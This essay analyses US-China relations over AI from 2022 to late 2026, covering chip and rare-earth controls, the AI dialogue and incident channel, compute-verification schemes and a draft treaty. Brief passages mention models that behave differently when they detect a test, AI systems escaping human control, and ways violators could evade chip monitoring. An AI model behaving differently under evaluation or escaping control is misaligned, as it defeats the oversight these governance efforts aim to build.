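| April 2025 | China requires licences for seven rare earths, and the US halts sales of Nvidia's H20 chip | Escalation by both | Each cut off something the other needed |
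| July 2025 | US allows H20 sales again | Trade | Washington linked it to rare-earth supplies |
| September–October 2025 | US widens its export blacklist, and China widens its rare-earth controls | Escalation by both | Both reached companies in other countries |
| October 2025 | Busan truce | Trade | Each suspended its newest controls |
| December 2025 | US offers the more powerful H200 | Small concession | China promised nothing, but Washington takes a share of sales |
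| May 2026 | Agreement in Beijing to start AI talks | Declaration | It had no published terms |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | Declaration | It did not define an incident |
| September 2026 | Extension of the truce to 10 January 2027 | Matched restraint | Both kept holding back the measures they had suspended |
| October 2026 | China drafts export controls on 23 AI technologies | Mild escalation | Most AI technology would stay exportable |
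| 16 November 2026 | US tightens chip limits | Escalation | It also covers chips that Chinese firms rent abroad |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen understanding on human control | Declaration | The two governments describe it differently |
| Late November 2026 | US blacklists Megaspeed and other Asian companies | Escalation | It tightens enforcement of the chip limits |

Half of these 18 entries are escalations, and only one is a concession. Another historian might split or merge some entries, but concessions would probably still be uncommon.

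### Chips and rare earths

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring companies to get a licence before selling China the most powerful AI chips or the equipment to make advanced chips. The department said it wanted to keep this technology from China's military. Three weeks earlier, however, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Chinese officials therefore had reason to think that Washington wanted to hold back the whole country, not just its military.

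Nvidia then designed slower chips for China that met the limits, and a year later the department restricted those too. In December 2024 it also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to work quickly.

China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of rare earths, since it refines about 90 percent of the world's supply. In April 2025, it began requiring licences to export seven of them in response to President Trump's tariffs. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week in May because it lacked rare-earth magnets. The US government had meanwhile stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. It reversed that decision in July, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the reversal to a deal on rare earths.

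That autumn the two governments retaliated against each other, much like tit-for-tat players once restraint has broken down. On 29 September the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. On 9 October China announced that foreign manufacturers would need its permission to export products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, with special scrutiny for advanced chips and for AI with possible military uses. The next day Trump threatened a further 100 percent tariff.

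Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Xi warned against "a vicious cycle of mutual retaliation" and named AI as one area where the two countries could work together, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). The United States suspended its new blacklist rule for a year, and China suspended its October controls, which mostly returned export controls to where they had stood five weeks earlier. The United States also halved its 20 percent tariff over fentanyl, and China agreed to buy American soybeans.

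The two governments also described the deal differently. The White House wrote in *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) that China would "effectively eliminate" its "current and proposed export controls" on rare earths and other critical minerals. China's commerce ministry said only that it would suspend the October measures for a year. The April 2025 licensing system remained in place.

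The difference mattered in September 2026, when, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), the White House was still pressing China to return rare-earth shipments to "appropriate levels". An American relying on the White House text could conclude that China had broken its word, and a Chinese official could answer that China had never promised so much. Washington and Moscow had a similar problem after 1991, when they turned out to mean different things by "central storage".

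### Why the H200 offer persuaded nobody

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. The chip has more than six times the processing power of the H20. Trump did not require China to give anything in return, so this is the closest thing in the record to a unilateral accommodation.

Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes what followed. Rules issued in January 2026 required the chips to pass through the United States for testing. The Commerce Department approved around ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips each, or about 750,000 in all. By late May, Nvidia had not delivered any. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there was still a "paucity of orders".

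Trump's explanation in May was that the Chinese "want to develop their own". The Fudan researchers think this ignores the American conditions. Chinese officials worried that someone might tamper with the chips during testing, and accepting the conditions could look like recognizing Washington's authority over supply chains. Both explanations are probably partly right. Chinese chips made up more than 41 percent of AI accelerator shipments in China in 2025, so the government had a domestic industry to protect as well as objections to the American conditions.

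If China had bought all 750,000 chips, the United States would have made a concession it could not reverse, because it can refuse new licences but cannot recall chips already running in Chinese data centres. The offer would still have been weak evidence of friendly aims. Washington kept its best chips back and stood to earn money from the sales, and Lutnick had said of the H20 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". A United States that wanted lasting dominance over China could have made the same offer for that reason, so in Kydd's terms *q* was close to 1.

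### Talks from Geneva to Beijing

Chinese and American officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and issued no joint statement. The White House said its officials had raised "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). China's foreign ministry said Chinese officials had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Neither side offered to act on the other's complaint.

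Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published this commitment in nearly the same words, and they have not done so for any commitment on military AI since. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar promise in 2022, so the commitment was newer for China than for the United States.

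The statement still required little of either country. Neither had a known plan to let a computer launch its missiles, and even a government seeking conquest would want to control its own nuclear weapons. The statement also gave neither side a way to check the other's command systems. It is probably most useful to officials in each government, who can cite it if their own military proposes to automate too much.

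The two governments never scheduled a second round of the Geneva talks after Trump took office in January 2025, and the subject came up again only when he visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May China's foreign ministry said the two leaders had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI.

Bessent gave the American version on CNBC during the visit. "The two AI superpowers are going to start talking," he said, as the Fudan researchers report. The Star's *Bessent to CNBC* reports that he wanted a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". The Fudan researchers point out that this moves the discussion away from military competition between the two states. Such a protocol is easier to agree on because Washington and Beijing could keep powerful models from terrorists without limiting what either builds for its own military.

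The May summit produced one phrase that both governments have kept using, a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". In the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), this relationship was to rest on "fairness and reciprocity". By September the White House had added "respect" and put it first, as Chinese officials do. Washington gave up nothing by adding the word, but it may have mattered to Beijing, since disputes over status had helped to wreck several earlier partnerships.

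The two sides disagree on what the phrase means. A Wall Street Journal report in To Vima described Trump's aim as opening China's market to American business. Xi wanted a predictable relationship in which Washington did not get in the way of China's rise. Their dealings over chips have fallen well short of the relationship Xi wanted.

### The September agreement in two versions

Officials discussed AI during a round of trade talks just before Xi's state visit to Washington in late September 2026. China's commerce ministry called this the two sides' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This meant that the officials who bargain over tariffs and soybeans were also handling AI. They have the authority to make deals, but the arrangement also makes it easier for either side to use safety talks as a bargaining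 chip.

After the visit, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its fact sheet, in which American officials also said the two countries had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Trump prefers the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. But Xinhua, China's state news agency, kept the old term in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", while Xinhua reported a round "to be held in November".

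Both versions left out how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what either side would tell the other. Commentators in China saw the same gap. 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from a social media account linked to Chinese state television, reported that negotiators had run short of time in September and hoped to settle specifics in November. It listed what they needed to decide:

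- what counts as a major risk, or as a serious loss of control over a model
- which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and with what information
- what happens if one side fails to report

Otherwise, it warned, the channel would remain a verbal promise. So far the two governments have agreed to it only in principle. If they settled these points, the channel would become a form of reciprocal restraint, because each would give up some of its freedom to hide an embarrassing failure.

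The two governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that, two days after the White House published its fact sheet, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. A hotline between two capitals can operate despite this disagreement. It would be a much greater obstacle to common limits on AI development, because other countries would have to accept those limits too.

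The summit's most practical security result may have been a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two countries' armed forces, which was outside AI. China's foreign ministry said the two sides would sign it, according to ABC News. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the leaders finished without a formal AI agreement, and argues that the two countries need a habit of talking before they face an emergency.

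### Three weeks of controls and one of handshakes

On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reported that the ministry expected most AI technology to stay freely exportable and aimed partly to prevent misuse. The draft exempts technology already public. This is the mildest escalation in the record, and China could defend it as copying what Washington has done since 2022.

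American officials prepared for the Shenzhen summit with both offers and restrictions. On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American group that promotes ties with China, that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a report on ChinaTechNews. According to the same report, Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails when he agreed to the alert system in September, because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

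Six days after that speech, and three days before Trump and Xi met, the Commerce Department tightened its chip limits again. The new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power they could not buy at home. That day, reporters asked China's foreign ministry about an AI supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries. According to China News Service, spokesperson Mao Ning criticized closed and exclusive "small circles" but said Beijing and Washington were still in touch about the summit.

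Xi's meeting with Trump went ahead as scheduled on 19 November and lasted an hour. Beforehand, Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Bessent presented an understanding on military AI as one of the summit's major achievements. He is most widely quoted as saying that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But in the same interview he also described narrower promises, one that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" and another that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved.

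The last version would allow a commander to approve an operation and then leave the software to choose every target. China's official account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". It does not mention military decisions. The Lima statement was narrower, but both governments published it.

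A few days later Washington went back to restrictions. Caixin reported that by 24 November it had added Megaspeed and other Southeast Asian companies, including one with links to Alibaba, to its export blacklist.

It is unclear whether the AI dialogue due in November took place. In Caixin that day, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the round as set for November. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so Washington could claim that the leaders' conversation met its own wording, "by November 2026". That conversation would be harder to describe as the separate round that Xinhua announced.

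There is no public sign that the incident channel works either. On 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff it or what would follow an alert. The channel could exist in secret, as some contacts before Nixon's visit to China did, but a hotline is useful only if the officials on duty know it exists and may use it.

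### Whether either side has made a costly concession

An expansionist government could have made every conciliatory move in this record. It would have suspended controls at Busan if it needed the other side's goods, and signed general statements about human control. It might value an incident channel more than a peaceful government would, since news of a rival's failures is useful intelligence.

Almost all of these moves are also much easier to reverse than Gorbachev's troop cuts of 1988. The United States could quickly restore its suspended blacklist rule by publishing a notice in the Federal Register, and China could restore its rare-earth controls just as quickly.

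Neither government has given up anything comparable in AI itself. No American laboratory has slowed its work because of an understanding with Beijing, and China has not offered to limit its models or let foreigners inspect a data centre.

The record on response is somewhat better. The Busan truce lasted its full year, and in September the two leaders extended it by two months. They have continued to meet despite new American chip limits and Chinese draft controls. In July 2024, by contrast, China broke off nuclear arms talks because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan.

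Still, this restraint is weak evidence of what either government wants. Each keeps its suspended measures in reserve because it knows the other can hurt it, and an expansionist state would do the same. Restraint is better evidence when a government could have gained by abandoning it, and neither has been in that position over chips and rare earths since it learned how much damage the other could do.

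On this evidence, the United States and China have reached a partial détente with AI on its agenda, but they have not completed even the first phase of the sequence.

### Talking from ahead and from behind

Bessent said in May that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". He called keeping that lead "of utmost importance" and said the US lead was why China was interested in guardrails.

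Kupchan expects the stronger rival to move first by making a concession, because it is secure enough to do so. Bessent instead treated the American lead in AI as a reason for China to negotiate, and spoke of applying "US best practices, US values" and then taking them "out to the world". By November he described the lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using against computer networks.

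Chinese officials have long been wary of limits that would fix them in second place. In July 2020 Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's head of arms control, said China would gladly join nuclear talks with the United States and Russia if Washington first cut its arsenal to China's level. The same objection applies to AI, since stopping at today's capabilities would keep the trailing country behind. The Fudan researchers suspect that Bessent's plan is an attempt to write the rules for everyone. They think China may discuss safety and stable supplies, but will not accept "conditional approval" of its chip purchases in place of fair access to the market.

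Argentina and Brazil had a milder version of this problem, which eased once Brazil could enrich uranium too. If the United States and China resemble them, talks will become easier as China catches up, the opposite of what Bessent argues. But Brazil and Argentina wanted enrichment mainly for prestige and fuel. If American officials believe that AI could give one side a decisive military advantage, they will see a shrinking lead as a reason to race.

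It is also unclear how large the American lead is. Bessent called China "substantially behind us", but the Fudan researchers cite Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent in March 2026 on Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences. They also quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January that the gap was a matter of months. The United States is further ahead in chips, where Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind". Washington therefore gains more from restricting chips than from almost anything else it does about Chinese AI, so easing those restrictions would be its biggest concession and is, for now, the one it is least likely to make.

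### A truce or the start of restraint

Many of these facts fit a truce between two rivals who need time, China to build chips that can replace Nvidia's and the United States to find rare earths elsewhere. Each government is trying to end its dependence on the other, and each would be freer to escalate once it had done so. The short extension of the truce also fits this reading, because two governments that trusted each other would have little need to renew their restraint every few months. Britain, by contrast, set no expiry date when it brought its squadrons home from the Americas.

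Other observers see signs of a more stable relationship. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press in September that the new working-level and military contacts suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that starting with easy subjects such as farm trade could build trust for harder ones. Governments in Kupchan's successful cases also often put off their hardest disputes. In Shenzhen, according to Xinhua, the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their new relationship.

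Much of this depends on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that "we are never going to have a problem" as long as the two of them were in charge. Trump has to leave office in January 2029, and the ministries that would have to carry on the policy have so far produced most of the escalations.

The truce reading is stronger at present because it explains the new controls as well as the summits. But it does not rule out a better outcome. Rivals who agree to a pause for selfish reasons may come to prefer it, and a year without retaliation has at least shown each government that the other can keep a limited bargain. The readings would predict different behavior if one side no longer needed the truce. If American manufacturers found enough rare earths outside China and Washington still left its blacklist rule suspended, Chinese officials would have much better evidence of restraint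 than anything in the record so far.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters reported in November that the future of the truce would probably be left to that meeting, along with tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country. The truce runs out on 10 January 2027.

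## What AI changes, and the first steps that have been proposed

When Gorbachev withdrew and disbanded tank divisions, the United States could watch them leave by satellite, and the Soviet Union could not quickly rebuild them. A government could not prove in the same way that it had deleted its most powerful AI model. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that the largest openly released models take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Developers also make many copies during training, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. The nearest equivalent to a tank division in AI is therefore a stock of chips, which are physical, expensive and slow to replace.

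AI also changes what the United States and China have to reassure each other about. Britain and the United States bargained mainly over territory and a canal, but Washington and Beijing each also worry about power the other might have in a few years.

### Why promises about future power are hard to believe

Britain and Germany faced a commitment problem in 1912 because neither could be sure how the other would use its strength later. Whether such a problem rules out a bargain depends on how much power will shift and how much the two sides would lose by fighting.

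Suppose two states, A and B, are in dispute over something worth 100. Each would have a 50 percent chance of winning a war today, and each would lose 10 from the fighting whether it won or not. War is then worth 40 to each on average, so both would do better with an even split.

Now suppose AI will raise B's chance of winning to 80 percent. War will then be worth 70 to B, so B will demand at least 70 and leave A with 30 or less. B may sincerely promise today to stick to an even split, but A has no reason to expect B to keep that promise once it is stronger. Fighting now is worth 40 to A, so A does better by fighting than by waiting and getting 30 or less.

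| B's future chance of winning | What war would then be worth to B | Most that A could then keep | What war now is worth to A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 50 | 40 | An even split can last |
| 70% | 60 | 40 | 40 | A is indifferent between war and waiting |
| 80% | 70 | 30 | 40 | No promise of an even split is believable |

In this example, bargaining fails when the shift in power exceeds the two sides' combined losses from fighting, which are 20. It therefore fails if one side's power rises from 50 to 80 percent, a shift of 30, but not if it rises to 60 percent, a shift of 10.

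B could still prevent a war by giving A, in advance, something worth 15 that B could never take back. A would then end up with 45 and B with 55, which is better for both than fighting. A gradual shift in power also helps, because B can compensate A along the way. Robert Powell, whose 2006 article is a standard account of the problem, emphasized shifts that are both large and rapid.

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so each could lose far more than 10 in a war. If each side lost 40 by fighting, even a rise to 80 percent would leave room for a bargain. Sabotage involves much smaller losses than war, so a smaller expected shift could make it worthwhile. *Before parity*, a spring 2026 essay in China Books Review, argues that the further behind China thinks it is, the more reason it has to sabotage American AI.

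The balance in AI can change within months, while past rapprochements often took a decade or more. In October 2026, China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* reported Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that the best Chinese models trailed American ones on benchmark scores by about 15 percent early in the year, 9 percent in May and 3 percent after a September release.

Benchmark scores are a poor guide to who would win a war, and nobody knows how much AI will change the outcome. But each government can see itself as the side that will lose ground. Chinese leaders may fear that an American lead will grow as AI speeds up AI research, while American leaders may fear that China will catch up and then overtake them.

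### Promising not to use a decisive advantage

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could reassure rivals who expect it to win the AI race. These rivals might fear that AI will give the United States a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to get its way on everything, indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that it will, since the United States would also have to protect itself from nuclear retaliation. But a government that feared for its survival might attack before it knew whether AI would provide such an advantage.

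A president who wanted to reassure other states would face two difficulties. America's conduct today is a poor guide to how it would behave if it had far more power and other states could no longer punish it. Its aims could also change, because a new president took office or because dominance became tempting once it was within reach.

Costly signals work less well in this situation, because a state that expected to dominate the world soon would sacrifice almost anything to avoid an attack before then. An expansionist state would gain the most from avoiding an attack, so it would make the same sacrifices as a peaceful one.

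A penalty for breaking the promise works better than a payment made in advance to prove good faith. In the example, B could gain 20 by abandoning an even split, getting 70 instead of 50. A could believe B's promise if B would face a penalty of more than 20 for breaking it. Patell and Guest show in a formal model that a promise can restrain an aggressive state only if the penalty is at least as large as the state's gain from domination. Damage to America's reputation would probably not be enough, because voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary.

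They suggest several measures that the United States could begin soon:

- writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how American AI models should behave
- appointing military and political leaders with a record of restraint
- giving Congress more control over first strikes and covert action
- telling more members of Congress about secret weapons programmes that rely on AI

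None of these steps would bind a determined president, and some could backfire. For example, a new rule about AI-designed weapons might convince Beijing that the United States was about to have them.

A more speculative proposal would put a large number of American chips in a country where Washington has little control. American companies could keep using the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The United States would lose little while it kept its word, so the arrangement could last indefinitely. But it would work only if the chips remained valuable to the United States after AI had made it far richer, and the United States might be able to take them back by force. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such an arrangement today.

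Reassurance is easier if rivals are uncertain. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then get it, and a 50% chance that it would then use it to destroy their government. They would put the overall danger at one in eight. A measure that halved the last probability would reduce the danger to one in sixteen, which might be enough to make a preventive attack look foolish. Persuading a rival not to attack takes much less reassurance than persuading it to stop planning for war, so these measures could support a détente long before they produced a rapprochement.

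### What inspectors could check

Governments can count chips more easily than they can monitor ideas. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, found that many steps in the supply chain for advanced chips have only one to three suppliers, while nuclear-related goods under export controls have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, housed in large data centres that use a great deal of electricity.

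| What an agreement might limit | How a rival could check | How a violator could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Factory records, inspections, and chips that report their location | Smuggling, or stocks at military sites |
| Large data centres | Satellite images, electricity use and visits | Training one model across many small sites |
| Large training runs | Monitoring equipment on chips in declared data centres | Tampering with the equipment |
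| Research on algorithms | Interviews with researchers, and whistleblowers | Working in secret, since an idea needs no special building |
| Models inside a company | Tests carried out with the company's help | Keeping an undeclared copy |

Limiting training is much easier than limiting use. Once a company has trained a model, only a few chips are needed to run it, so inspectors looking for a forbidden model would have to search a vast number of small sites. Barnett therefore argues that governments need to prevent anyone from training dangerous models in the first place.

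Monitoring equipment that can distinguish training from ordinary use is still at the prototype stage. If neither side trusted it, each could switch off its chips and let the other's inspectors confirm that the power was off. That would be convincing, but both would lose the benefits of the AI systems those chips were running.

The more serious weakness of a limit on computing is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model now takes 10^26 operations to train (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and an agreement bans training runs above 10^24.

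| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after one year | Operations needed after two years | Time until the model fits under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 10^25 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 1.1 years |

Negotiators could keep lowering the limit, but it would then cover smaller clusters and more research that is harmless. Inspectors from ABACC, the agency Argentina and Brazil share, don't have this problem because the amount of uranium needed for a bomb doesn't shrink several-fold every year.

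A lasting limit would therefore also have to slow research on algorithms, which is among the hardest activities to check. Barnett suggests that governments could track and interview the fairly small number of people able to advance the field. But companies are trying to automate that research, and if they succeed, interviews with human researchers will reveal much less.

Barnett also considers which developments governments could reverse. They could change their minds about admitting inspectors, but it would be difficult to recover chips that had spread around the world, and almost impossible to recall a published model or make people forget a better algorithm. Since nobody can say in advance when it will be too late, Barnett recommends starting to track chips now.

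Barnett wants to keep chipmaking in a few places, partly through export controls on manufacturing equipment. This advice is reasonable, but following it could damage relations because Chinese officials see such controls as an attempt to hold their country back. The policy could therefore make limits easier to verify but also make Beijing less willing to accept them.

### A staged path to limits

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty. Scher and colleagues argue that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction, and that even a 10 percent chance of this is unacceptable. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, as does Barnett, who helped write the draft, so the two papers are not independent opinions.

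The proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Training DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the upper limit. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move into a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence.

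They describe six stages by which the United States and China might get there, as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation.

| Stage | What the two countries would do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Pledge not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips |
| 2 | Set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems and data centres, and give notice of major training runs |
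| 3 | Negotiate limits and test ways to verify them |
| 4 | Bring the treaty into force |
| 5 | Work out how to build superintelligence safely |
| 6 | Build it with those safeguards in place |

The incident channel agreed in September 2026 is part of the second stage, but the two governments have not made the first-stage pledge on infrastructure.

The early stages resemble past confidence-building. The reports and notices in the second stage would be particularly useful, because each government could check them against its own intelligence and build up a record of whether the other told the truth. The third and fourth stages would be much harder, because two governments that had only exchanged information would have to give up developing the technology they consider most important to their future power.

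The draft would also let the United States or China block an inspection of itself. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the treaty's Executive Council approved the inspection by consensus, and the two countries would be the council's first members. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a model for the draft, avoids this problem by letting an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its council votes against it. The draft partly compensates by giving both countries all the information the inspectors collect and letting each do its own intelligence work.

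Enforcement is the most dangerous part of the treaty. As a last resort, it would let members sabotage or bomb facilities developing superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think stating this openly would deter cheating. But between two nuclear powers, a mistaken accusation could lead to the war that reassurance is supposed to prevent.

The treaty's proponents accept that it would give up useful AI, end the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk exposing secrets. They also accept that governments lack the will to adopt it now, and they estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The treaty is worth these drawbacks only to governments that share its proponents' view of the danger, but the first two stages make sense even for governments that don't.

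### Sharing safety knowledge with a rival

American and Chinese nuclear scientists began working together after the political opening of the early 1970s. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that the United States led the field and that China, a latecomer, was eager to learn. Kupchan would expect leaders to reconcile first and specialists to follow, as they did here.

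A government may have reason to help a rival make its weapons safer before the two reconcile, since an accident in the rival's arsenal could start a war. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examines when governments do this. It covers American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, including some that failed. The best-known example is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. The United States told the Soviet Union about these locks in the early 1960s, when they were fairly simple, but declined to share more advanced ones with China in the 1990s.

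According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), Ding emphasizes the influence of the technology's complexity and the trust between the two sides. A government can pass on a simple idea without revealing much, and the rival's engineers can develop it themselves. Sharing a complex safety system requires specialists to discuss it in detail, and each side may then learn about weaknesses in the other's weapons.

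AI safety includes both kinds of knowledge. A laboratory can easily tell a rival that some models behave differently when they detect a test. Showing the rival how to contain such a model might require giving it access to the model.

American specialists disagree about how much the United States should cooperate with China on AI. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) also draws on the example of the nuclear locks, but warns that helping China with safety could improve its AI. It considers incident reporting and risk management methods safer subjects than technical cooperation.

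Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, favours talks between the United States and China on how to test models for extreme risks. The two sides could compare how they organize "red teams", which try to make a model misbehave, without sharing the specific prompts that work or sensitive biological knowledge. He notes that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that a founder of Anthropic found the results similar to his company's. If Chinese laboratories already know this much about testing, the United States has less to lose by discussing it.

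Singer also suggests that the official talks in Geneva in 2024 achieved so little partly because the Americans brought technical experts while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts.

Unofficial meetings have continued when official ones have stopped. In July 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, held a dialogue with two Chinese organizations near Beijing. They met at a nuclear security centre that the American and Chinese governments had opened together ten years earlier. Strategic competition has since derailed official work on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026).

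Leading American and Chinese scientists have discussed extreme risks from AI at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, including sessions in Beijing and Shanghai. Such meetings can produce ideas and personal contacts that officials can use later, but they cannot commit a government. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told an audience in October 2026 that it mattered to have "that kind of green light from the top in China".

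### Who can concede when companies own the models

Britain could bring its squadrons home because it owned them, but the most capable American models belong to companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A president who wanted to offer a pause or an inspection would need the companies' agreement or the legal power to force them. China's leading models also belong to companies, though the Communist Party has more ways to make them comply.

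A company's restraint reveals little about its government's aims. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only a selected group of institutions access to Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws. A Chinese official could reasonably see this as evidence of Anthropic's caution rather than of America's friendliness.

A company's progress can look to a rival country like a threat from the company's government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated the success of AlphaGo, a program from the British company DeepMind, as a sign of American power because Google owned DeepMind. Such analysts have since gained stronger evidence linking American AI companies to their government. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

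But the companies do not always cooperate with their government. *Before parity* notes that Washington labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over the military use of its technology. Outsiders therefore cannot assume that a company will do what its government wants or keep the promises its government makes.

Companies can also lobby against limits. Barnett expects them to resist because their leaders believe in building advanced AI and stand to gain personally from it, but considers their influence an obstacle that governments could still reverse. The companies' engineers know the systems best, so they would have to help design any workable inspection. A president would therefore have to bargain with the companies and Beijing at the same time, and might need a law to make the result last.

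### AI as a common threat

Dangerous AI could bring the United States and China together, as the Soviet Union did in the 1970s, only if both governments see it as a threat to themselves. The danger could come from terrorists and criminals who misuse AI, or from AI systems that escape human control.

Preventing others from misusing AI is the easier basis for cooperation, because neither government wants terrorists to have a biological weapon or the means to attack its banks. The closest precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to stop other countries from getting the bomb while they kept their own. In a study that Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both saw an interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

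But many of the AI abilities that terrorists could misuse are also useful to armies and spy agencies. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, gives the example of finding unknown security flaws, and doubts that either country would give up its own ability to exploit them. The two governments could therefore agree to keep such tools from others while still preparing to use them on each other. The American and Soviet governments did much the same with nuclear weapons and remained rivals.

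Loss of control is a deeper shared danger, since an AI system that no one could stop might harm both the United States and China, whichever one built it. When the two countries shared the Soviet threat in the 1970s, both could arm against it, and each gained when the other grew stronger. But an AI system that escaped control would probably come from an American or Chinese laboratory, so fear of it gives each government another reason to fear the other's progress.

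A malfunction could also look like a deliberate attack. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian, deputy director of a centre for international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that officials may be unable to tell which it is, and that AI leaves them little time to find out.

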